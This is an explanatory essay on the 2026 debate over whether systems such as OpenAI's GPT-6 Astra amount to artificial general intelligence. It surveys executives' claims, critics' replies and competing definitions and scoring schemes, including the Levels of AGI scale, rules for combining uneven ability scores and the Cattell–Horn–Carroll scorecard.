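# Are current AI systems generally intelligent, and what does their usefulness show?

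## The question and the claims made in 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability. Narrow AI is capable only in one task or a small family of tasks. A pocket calculator, for example, is better at arithmetic than any human, but it is narrow because it can do nothing else. During 2026, several executives and investors, and a few academics, said that AGI already exists. Others denied it, and some, including the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the term was too poorly defined to matter.

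The systems in dispute are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text, and often images, to produce text, code and tool commands. When someone asks ChatGPT for a letter to their landlord, an LLM writes it. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. To book a tennis court, for example, an agent might open the club's website, find a free hour and fill in the form. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, lists a tennis booking among OpenAI's demonstrations of GPT-6 Astra, the model it released on 3 September.

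The harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. In the tennis court example, it shows the model the screen, carries out its clicks and records the hours the model has already tried. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. A benchmark score reflects both the model and its harness. In September, Astra got two very different scores on the same benchmark, though Business Standard points out that the model had not changed between runs.

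### Where the term came from

Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud, who used it in a little-noticed 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference while he was a graduate student at the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and could be used in nearly any operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

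A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same term without knowing of Gubrud. Legg was working with Ben Goertzel, Cassio Pennachin and others on a book about machines that could handle a wide range of problems. Goertzel had considered "real AI" and "strong AI". Legg proposed "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, and the field took the term from him. Goertzel's definition in the book required some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. Several people who deny that AGI has arrived still require systems to meet that last condition.

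The term "artificial general intelligence" had a polemical purpose. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks, such as the chess that IBM's Deep Blue played against Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as a pejorative because it divided her colleagues into those pursuing the real goal and those supposedly wasting their time. A vague term was enough to distinguish two research programmes, but the vagueness becomes a problem when people use the term to claim that AGI has been achieved.

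The meaning of "AGI" has also drifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and it is separate from performance, which is how well the system does a given task. A calculator has superhuman performance but almost no generality, while the first LLMs, Musser observes, were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas thinks that AGI in the older sense, as opposed to narrow AI, arrived years ago, and he and Peter Norvig said so in a 2023 essay. That same year, a team at Microsoft described OpenAI's GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Some of the disagreement about the 2026 claims is about whether AGI is meant in the older or the newer sense.

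### Who said what, and when

In January the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital said that AGI was here, on the practical ground that AI systems can already get things done. In February four academics in San Diego argued in *Nature* that LLMs have already shown enough competence to count as AGI.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, followed in March on Lex Fridman's podcast. His claim depends heavily on Fridman's test for AGI, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Fridman asked whether that was five to twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that Fridman "didn't say forever", so a company that reached $1 billion and then collapsed would pass. Later in the conversation he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero percent. Kahn notes that few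 AI researchers accept Fridman's test. It covers one achievement, which an AI might manage without many of the abilities that people have.

Reports disagree about who gave the definition. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, writes that Huang "defined the word himself". Kahn, writing a week after the podcast, attributes the definition to Fridman, and Huang's reply ("You said a billion") confirms Kahn's account.

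Earlier in the year, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, placed AGI in the future. He says in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI". On 3 September he briefed reporters on Astra and said that people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Axios reports that he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

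Brockman's most widely reported remark was blunter: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Reports describe the occasion differently, but all are consistent with a single launch briefing. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says he made the remark on a media call, when asked whether Astra marked the arrival of AGI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* takes it from The Verge's account of a press briefing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) quotes it without giving the occasion. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) credits the Washington Post for a shorter version, "I think we're there", and reports that Brockman left readers to decide for themselves.

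Brockman was more tentative when he spoke at greater length. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said he had once expected a point in time that everyone would agree on. He told Fortune (2026) that AGI had instead come in bits and pieces.

When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman, its president, replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, by Siegler, quotes the exchange from Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack. Business Standard reports that the launch materials make no formal claim either. Headlines saying that OpenAI declared AGI therefore go further than the company did, because Brockman was giving his own view.

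Huang, with fewer reservations, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, and in the same post advertised the Nvidia chips that had trained it. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that 400,000 more chips were on the way. This time Huang offered no definition, and Roytburg points out that his claim no longer mentioned the billion-dollar company. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that he had called the term effectively meaningless shortly before the post.

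By late November, claims of general intelligence had given way to claims of superintelligence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he named no model and offered no evidence in the post. Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote more cautiously the same day that "superintelligence is arriving" and that AI might soon do AI research on its own.

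Yann LeCun, a well-known critic of the idea that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence, replied to Musk that there is still no car that drives itself everywhere without human help, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. The two men were addressing different questions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if it holds up, would show astonishing performance in mathematics, but LeCun's objection was about generality, which proving a theorem cannot demonstrate.

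### Denials and refusals

Some critics accept that "AGI" means something but say that current systems fall short of it. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubts that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he confidently predicts that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", though he finds the models astounding. He had asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, tells Musser that it works faster than he does but does nothing he could not do alone, and that it lacks a creative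 spark.

Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, responded to Huang's September post by asking whether Huang had a financial incentive. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn up a list of ten achievements by which to judge AI, including laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make concrete what a well-educated adult can do. The film and video game tasks fit that purpose, but very few well-educated adults could write the screenplay, so failing that task would only show that a system can't match an exceptional person.

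The most telling denial may come from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who has as much reason as anyone to announce success. In an October interview, he said AGI was two to three years away, down from his earlier estimate of three to five. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that forecast alongside the gaps he had named in April: systems do not keep learning from new experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and make basic errors of logic between brilliant answers.

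Other people reject the question. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says that no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had gone further in 2024, telling Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also dismissed the term AGI at times. On the podcast *Sources* he called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* dates the remark to days before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it, but at about the same time he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term".

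### Who gains from the label

Nvidia sells the chips that Huang praised in his post, and Sequoia invests in technology companies. OpenAI launched Astra ahead of a planned stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times. These interests are good reasons to check a claim before repeating it, but they do not make it false. Marcus's question to Huang is fair, but answering it would not show what Astra can do. Interests also do not predict the statements very well. Altman has about as much at stake as Brockman, yet he called the word irrelevant in the same fortnight, and the San Diego academics made their claim although they do not sell chips.

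The term AGI once had legal consequences for OpenAI. Its 2019 agreement with Microsoft covered the models it developed before AGI but excluded AGI itself. The Information reported that a later contract defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. While those terms applied, declaring that AGI had been reached would have cost someone a lot of money. Brockman could be relaxed in September partly because this was no longer true. Siegler thinks the term can now be used as marketing because it no longer has consequences.

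### Three questions in one

"Is this AGI?" combines three questions: what the systems can do, what would follow if the label applied, and what the label means. People often answer one of these questions with evidence about another.

We learn what the systems can do by observing them. Fridman's billion-dollar company is a useful case because, once the definition is fixed, the only open question is factual. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that this remains hypothetical until an agent alone, or one person with a model, has built one. When Huang said "I think it's now," he was guessing what an AI could achieve, and no one could yet point to an example.

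What follows from calling a system AGI depends on who has attached consequences to the term. Governments have begun to mention AGI in strategies and policies, and Mitchell warns that the choice of definition could change how those policies apply. Halperin looks for economic consequences instead. He argues that if investors expected AI to raise growth sharply, real interest rates (interest after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have climbed three to four points since 2021, and he attributes part of that to the big cloud companies' spending on AI. They rose little in response to Astra's release. This is decent evidence that investors do not expect explosive economic growth, but weak evidence about the systems themselves, since a machine could match an educated adult at every mental task and still be too expensive, or spread through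 firms too slowly, to affect bond yields.

Neither observation nor the bond market can determine what "AGI" means. OpenAI has sometimes described it as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Johnson replied by asking which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions, and with what tools and memory.

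## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Anyone who wants to answer Johnson's questions first has to define AGI, which means deciding which tasks count, which people to compare the system with, and how well it must do against them. They also have to decide how to combine good scores with bad ones, what tools and help to allow, and whether to judge the skills a system already has or its ability to gain new ones. Two people can agree on every test result for Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI because they made one of these choices differently.

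### The choices

The choice of tasks can determine whether a system counts as AGI before anyone tests it. Hassabis said in January 2026 that AGI must show all the cognitive abilities humans have, and he added the physical skill of elite athletes. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes the remarks and endorses the definition. No chatbot could meet it in full, because a chatbot has no body. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper usually called "Levels of AGI", think the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general, but they don't require it for AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which often needs a body.

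*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, lists mental faculties instead of tasks. Eight of its ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real tasks that most people manage. They admit that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical work.

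The choice of reference human matters just as much. Burnell and colleagues would test a demographically representative sample of adults who finished upper secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. Morris and colleagues mostly compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, so they would judge its written English against people who are literate and fluent. A model that drafts tenancy agreements better than most adults but worse than most property lawyers would pass if compared with the general public but fail if compared with the lawyers. In *Do we already have AGI?*, a post written months before Astra's release, Todd defends the stricter comparison on the grounds that employers hire people who specialise in the job rather than people at random.

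A definition must then say whether the system has to reach the median of the comparison group, reach its 90th percentile, or outperform everyone in it. It must also set a standard for reliability. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called the chatbots of 2023 AGI because of the range of things they could do. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, has generality without enough performance. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately, since a system that books a flight in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

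Tools complicate the comparison because people use them too. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools its makers built in, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and because the bare model's results would be a poor guide to its performance in use. They concede that this makes a model more intelligent whenever someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the web during a history quiz, the quiz measures how well it searches rather than how much it remembers. Burnell and colleagues would therefore give the human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fair but leaves open which tools to give both sides. A reader of Todd's post notes that a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without,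 and more still with the mathematics software Mathematica.

It is harder to decide how to count human help. Halperin's playlists reached Spotify, but only with three hours of his supervision, and a definition has to settle whether that success was the model's alone or shared with him.

Finally, a definition can be based on what a system can already do or on its ability to learn. A system might pass a long list of tests because its developers trained it for each one, then fail a task they did not foresee. Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote in 2007 of achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn because developers cannot prepare a system in advance for every possible use. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane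 Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg compares this to starting a job, where a new employee is not expected to know everything on the first day but has to learn over time. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from the text they are given, and think that a robust system should also keep what it learns.

### Combining uneven scores

Current systems are much better at some abilities than others, so whether they count as generally intelligent depends heavily on the rule for combining scores. For example, if the reference human scores 100 on each of ten abilities, a hypothetical system might score 150 on six, 90 on two and 10 on the other two. It might write, calculate and translate far better than the reference human, be nearly as good at reading diagrams, and forget almost everything from one day to the next. Five simple rules for combining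 these scores give the following results.

| Rule | Result | AGI, if the bar is 100? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 110 | Yes |
| Mean, with each score capped at 100 | 80 | No |
| Geometric mean | About 79 | No |
| Lowest score | 10 | No |
| Share of abilities at 100 or above | 60% | Yes if the rule asks for most abilities, no if it asks for nearly all |

The plain mean can overstate generality because surplus points in one ability make up for missing points in another. A pocket calculator that scored 1,000 for arithmetic and zero for the other nine abilities would also average 100, though nobody thinks a calculator is AGI.

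Capping each score at 100 stops the calculator from passing. But a capped mean can reach 100 only if every ability does, so requiring a mean of 100 amounts to using the lowest-score rule. The system scoring 80 has eight abilities near or above human level and two that barely exist, but its score is easy to misread as meaning that it is 80% of the way to human level in every ability.

The geometric mean (multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root) penalises low scores more heavily, and a single zero makes the result zero. High scores can still make up for low ones, but they have to be very high. If the six strong abilities rose from 150 to about 223, the geometric mean would reach 100 even with the two weakest abilities still at 10.

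*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a version of the lowest-score rule. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, learning, memory and tool use, takes the system's worst result in each family, and requires every family to pass a threshold before the system reaches a given level. The rule is appealing because in much real work a single missing ability can stop the job. An assistant who writes well but forgets every morning what the client asked for cannot run a project. But people would fail the rule too. Someone with a very poor sense of direction is still generally intelligent, and Morris and colleagues make the same point about the uneven performance of individual humans. The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. If the tester splits memory into memory for facts and memory for events, a weakness that had averaged out can become the lowest score.

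Burnell and colleagues try to avoid choosing a rule by reporting a system's whole profile, which gives the percentage of the human sample that it outperforms in each of ten faculties. They suggest that a system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness, one above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in it. They also think that a system that lags behind people in any faculty has not matched the generality of human intelligence, so their verdict on a system still depends on its lowest score.

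### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues also wanted to replace a single threshold for AGI with a scale. They rate systems on performance, which they measure against people, and on generality, for which they count only the tasks that a system does to a given standard. They combine six levels of performance with two categories of generality, narrow and general, and give examples of each.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
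| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
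| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The fourth level was called "Virtuoso" in the original version. A general system at the fifth would be artificial superintelligence. Morris and colleagues think many earlier definitions of AGI correspond best to the second level, "Competent AGI", while Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's fits "Emerging AGI" and OpenAI's fits "Exceptional AGI". Separating the levels is useful because it shows that some claims about AGI that seem to conflict are compatible. Agüera y Arcas can be right that AGI arrived years ago at level 1 even if Walsh is right that it hasn't arrived at a higher level.

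The scheme rates a system on what it can do, regardless of how, so consciousness is not a requirement. It also rates potential, so a system that could do a lawyer's work would count even if the law forbade anyone to use it. Performance in use can still fall short of potential. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" in principle but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most people cannot write the prompts that produce its best images. Autonomy has its own scale, from a person doing everything to an AI acting alone, because the owners of a very capable system may prefer to keep it under close control.

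The generality axis is much less developed than the performance axis. It has only two columns, so a system that handles half of all mental tasks has no obvious place. Morris and colleagues also don't settle how many tasks a system must pass. They first require the given performance on "most" cognitive tasks, but later say the share will probably be very high but short of 100%, without fixing a number. They also say a tester can show that a system is not AGI at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. The invented system, with 60% of its abilities at the required level, meets the first of these conditions and fails the other two.

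The latest version of the paper, from September 2025, still puts frontier language models at level 1 and says that no public system has reached "Competent AGI". Todd cites this update as evidence that AGI had not arrived, but the evidence is weak because the passage that rates the models is still dated September 2023 and discusses ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2. At that time, the models were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most tasks, including mathematics. Morris and colleagues have not applied the scale to Astra, and the 2023 rating doesn't show where it would fall.

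### Minimal AGI

Legg is an author of both Google DeepMind papers, but his own rule is simpler. On the Google DeepMind podcast, he said that an AI counts as "minimal AGI" once it can do the mental tasks that people can typically do. He argues that a lower standard would admit systems that fail at things we expect of people, and that a much higher one would exclude many people we consider generally intelligent.

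His test has two stages. The system first attempts a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which the testers know how people typically perform. A single failure rules it out. If it passes everything, a team spends a month or two looking for any mental task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may use any method, including looking inside the system. Finding such a task also rules the system out, but if the team finds none, Legg would say that minimal AGI has arrived for most practical purposes.

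Legg's rule adds a search for new low scores to the lowest-score rule. The search is a sensible defence against developers who train for the test, but the rule is just as severe. Legg's examples of failure in December 2025 included judging which of two cars is bigger when one is farther away, and counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. A system that discovered new mathematics but miscounted those lines would not be minimal AGI. Newer models may have overcome those weaknesses, but any other ordinary weakness would also disqualify them.

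AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton uses a definition that allows some failures. Todd quotes him as requiring an AI to at least match people at "nearly all of the cognitive things" they do. A system that equalled people on 98 of 100 mental tasks would plausibly meet this definition but fail Legg's test. Legg himself once used a looser phrase, "virtually all cognitive tasks". In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus called that wording a subtle redefinition that dramatically moved the goalposts from the position he and Legg had publicly discussed the year before.

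Legg's "full AGI" is a level above minimal AGI and covers everything human minds have achieved, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected minimal AGI in roughly two years and full AGI three to six years after that, or about 2031 to 2034. Hassabis, whose definition also requires the whole range of human achievement, said in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. The two DeepMind co-founders nearly agreed on full AGI, and seemed to differ by several years only because Legg's earlier date was for minimal AGI. Legg says he often finds that people with different timelines are using different definitions.

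Astra did not change the DeepMind co-founder's view. In September 2026, he told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved (CNA, *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*). He remained "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028.

### Low bars and high bars

The lowest bars require little more than broad usefulness, which is the idea behind the phrase "minimum viable AGI". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, describes a low bar in detail. In August 2025 the firm's analysts had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. They expected it to arrive in four stages. The first is also called "competent AGI", but the term is unrelated to the percentiles of Morris and colleagues. At this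 stage a system works within a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over days, notices gaps in its knowledge but doesn't reliably fill them, and improves its actions through memory and self-criticism.

Forrester judges that Astra passes. Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing an unfamiliar game, which counts as building tools. It barely meets the threshold for learning, because it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Collaboration is the weakest of the three, because models can clarify a goal through conversation, but not reliably. Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria a year before applying them. Yet a system that works "within a specific domain" under close supervision sounds much like a good narrow tool, which the word "general" in AGI was meant to exclude. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* complains more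 broadly that businesses claiming AGI is near usually rely on a much lower bar than the ability to do any intellectual task a human can, and that their claims have misled people as young as high-school students.

The ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage wrote down for their bet about AI at the end of 2027 set a much higher bar. Seven are things that an educated person or a competent professional can do, at least in part:

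- follow a new film and know when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries without making things up
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- turn a plain-language description into more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

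The remaining three are books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement.

Marcus and Brundage treat eight successes out of ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. Three of the tasks are prize-level, so to reach eight a system must do at least one thing that very few people have ever done. It seems backwards for a measure of generality to require such a rare achievement but not the ability to follow a film, which most people have.

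Forrester complains that several of the ten describe superintelligence rather than AGI, and accuses Marcus of raising the standard for AGI, much as he had accused Legg of lowering it. The complaint is partly right, because no ordinary definition of general intelligence requires a person to win a Nobel Prize. But people do win them, so a system that matched the winners would be at full AGI on Legg's scale and short of "Superhuman" on the scale of Morris and colleagues. Hassabis's definition also sets a higher standard than ordinary general intelligence. It compares a single machine with Einstein, Picasso, Mozart and an elite athlete together, and no human has matched all four.

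### Astra and the older tests

Huang and Brockman gave no definition in September, so the AGI Society, an organisation for researchers in the field, compared Astra with definitions and tests that others had proposed. The Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) appeared on 10 September, a week after the release, and begins with the oldest proposal, Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It also covers the Lovelace Test, in which a system has to create something its designers cannot explain by how they designed it, and Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Newer proposals include Levels of AGI and the ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage.

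The comparison shows how little direct evidence there was. For both the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models, and it notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Astra had many results on recent benchmarks, however. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages do not form a profile like the invented one, because each benchmark has its own difficulty and 100% does not mean human level. Averaging them into a verdict would require a human score for each benchmark.

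A test that has not been tried should not count as evidence for either side. Passing all the older tests would not settle much either, because they are based on different ideas of what matters. The Coffee Test, for example, needs a robot, which Morris and colleagues would not require for AGI. They also observe that the imitation game often shows how easily people are fooled. The AGI Society says there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

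A definition also has to settle what counts as one system, which most definitions skip. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. A company may own ten systems that together cover ten abilities without any one of them being general. But if a harness lets one model call on all the others, Burnell and colleagues would test the combination as a single system.

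### Whether "human level" means anything

In the theoretical preprint *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human level" has no fixed reference point. People differ in culture, education and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks, no agreed way to add up their abilities and no fixed time limit. He also denies that humans are general in any formal sense. They do well in the kinds of situation they have adapted to, but fail at long sums that are easy for a machine.

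His own definition makes the missing parts explicit. Whether an agent A is AGI depends on a family of tasks, a distribution μ (how often each task comes up), a performance measure Π and a budget B, which limits computing power, memory, practice, time and use of tools. The agent's generality is its expected performance on a task τ drawn from the distribution:

G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with τ drawn from μ.

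A stricter version takes the highest score that the agent reaches on all but a small fraction δ of tasks.

We can apply both versions to the invented system by treating each ability as one task. If the ten tasks come up equally often, G is the plain mean, 110. If the share of the two weakest tasks rises from 20% to 28% and the other eight shrink in proportion, G falls to the bar of 100, and any larger share puts the system below it. Under the stricter version, the system scores 150 for someone who tolerates failure on 40% of tasks, 90 if they tolerate 20%, and 10 if they tolerate 10%.

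Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI is undefined, rather than false, if it doesn't state a set of tasks, a distribution and a budget. This objection is fair to Huang's September post but much weaker against Burnell and colleagues, who name a population, would give people and machines the same tasks under the same conditions, and ask for the uncertainty in the results. Their standard is still relative to the people and tasks they choose. Majumdar calls "human level" a sociological comparison for that reason, but such comparisons can be true or false. Courts, for example, decide whether a surgeon met the standard of a competent colleague even though surgeons differ.

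He also argues that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case. The same family of theorems shows that no procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Engineers still learn a great deal by testing programs. Legg's months of searching for a failure could likewise justify confidence that a system is AGI without proving it.

### Degree and threshold

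Another doubt is whether the question has a yes-or-no answer. Scientific American quotes Altman saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", and that people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived. Todd accepts the reasoning behind this view. Systems vary in how many tasks they can do and how well they do each one, so any line between AGI and other systems is somewhat arbitrary. Legg also prefers a spectrum, although his test for minimal AGI gives a yes or a no.

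The argument is sound, but words without sharp boundaries can still have clear cases. A calculator is not AGI, and a system at 150 on all ten abilities would be. The invented system falls between them, so whether someone calls it AGI mainly reflects which rule they prefer for combining the scores. Describing AGI as a matter of degree still requires a rule. Someone who calls this system "80% AGI" should state that they have capped the scores and weighted the ten abilities equally.

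Todd also has a reason for putting the line at the human level. An AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, but one that can do almost everything a person can do could act independently, which would be more like adding workers to the economy than adding software. He thinks this could lead to explosive growth or to humans losing control, and worries that if people call present systems AGI, they will conclude that AGI is not very important. His argument has some merit, because a single missing ability is often enough to keep an AI from replacing a person. But jobs need different abilities. A system with no memory from one day to the next might replace a translator long before it could replace a project manager, so the change Todd describes would probably arrive job by job.

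For some purposes, which abilities a system has matters more than whether it meets a threshold for AGI. Morris and colleagues warn that a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning may be dangerous. That danger would be the same whether or not the system counted as AGI.

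## Scoring AI against the range of human mental abilities

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to settle most of the choices in defining AGI at once by publishing a definition with a scoring system. An AI earns points for each human mental ability it shows, and a total of 100% means AGI. By their count, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 scores 27% and its 2025 model GPT-5 scores 57%. The paper has 33 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus.

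### Ten abilities from human psychology

They define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". These terms roughly correspond to what the previous section called generality and performance. They used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities, to decide which abilities a well-educated adult has.

Psychologists built the theory from about a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose people who know many words also tend to know a lot of history, but are only slightly quicker than others at spotting matching shapes. Factor analysis would put vocabulary and history under one ability and shape-matching under another. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual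 processing below it, and narrow abilities such as finding a path through a maze at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the best-supported model of human intelligence and report that almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give in person now follow it, openly or not, though they also refer readers to its critics.

They derived ten domains, each worth 10 points, from the broad abilities. They left out touch and movement because they want to measure a mind rather than a body. The table gives example tests for each domain and the points the two models earned.

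| Domain | Examples of tests | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Common sense, school exams in science and history, current affairs | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Counting letters in a word, proofreading, writing an essay | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic word problems, competition algebra, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic puzzles, abstract patterns, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
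| Working memory | Reordering a list, comparing two tunes, answering questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a person, a story or a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil in a minute, answering factual questions without inventing anything | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Describing images, drawing diagrams, reading clocks | 0 | 4 |
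| Auditory processing | Transcribing noisy speech, holding a conversation, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, copying text, reacting to a signal, moving a mouse pointer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Some of the tests come from human psychology. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker works out which shape completes an abstract pattern. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. Other tests are AI benchmarks with a pass mark. For example, to earn the points for not inventing facts, a model without web search must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in the SimpleQA benchmark.

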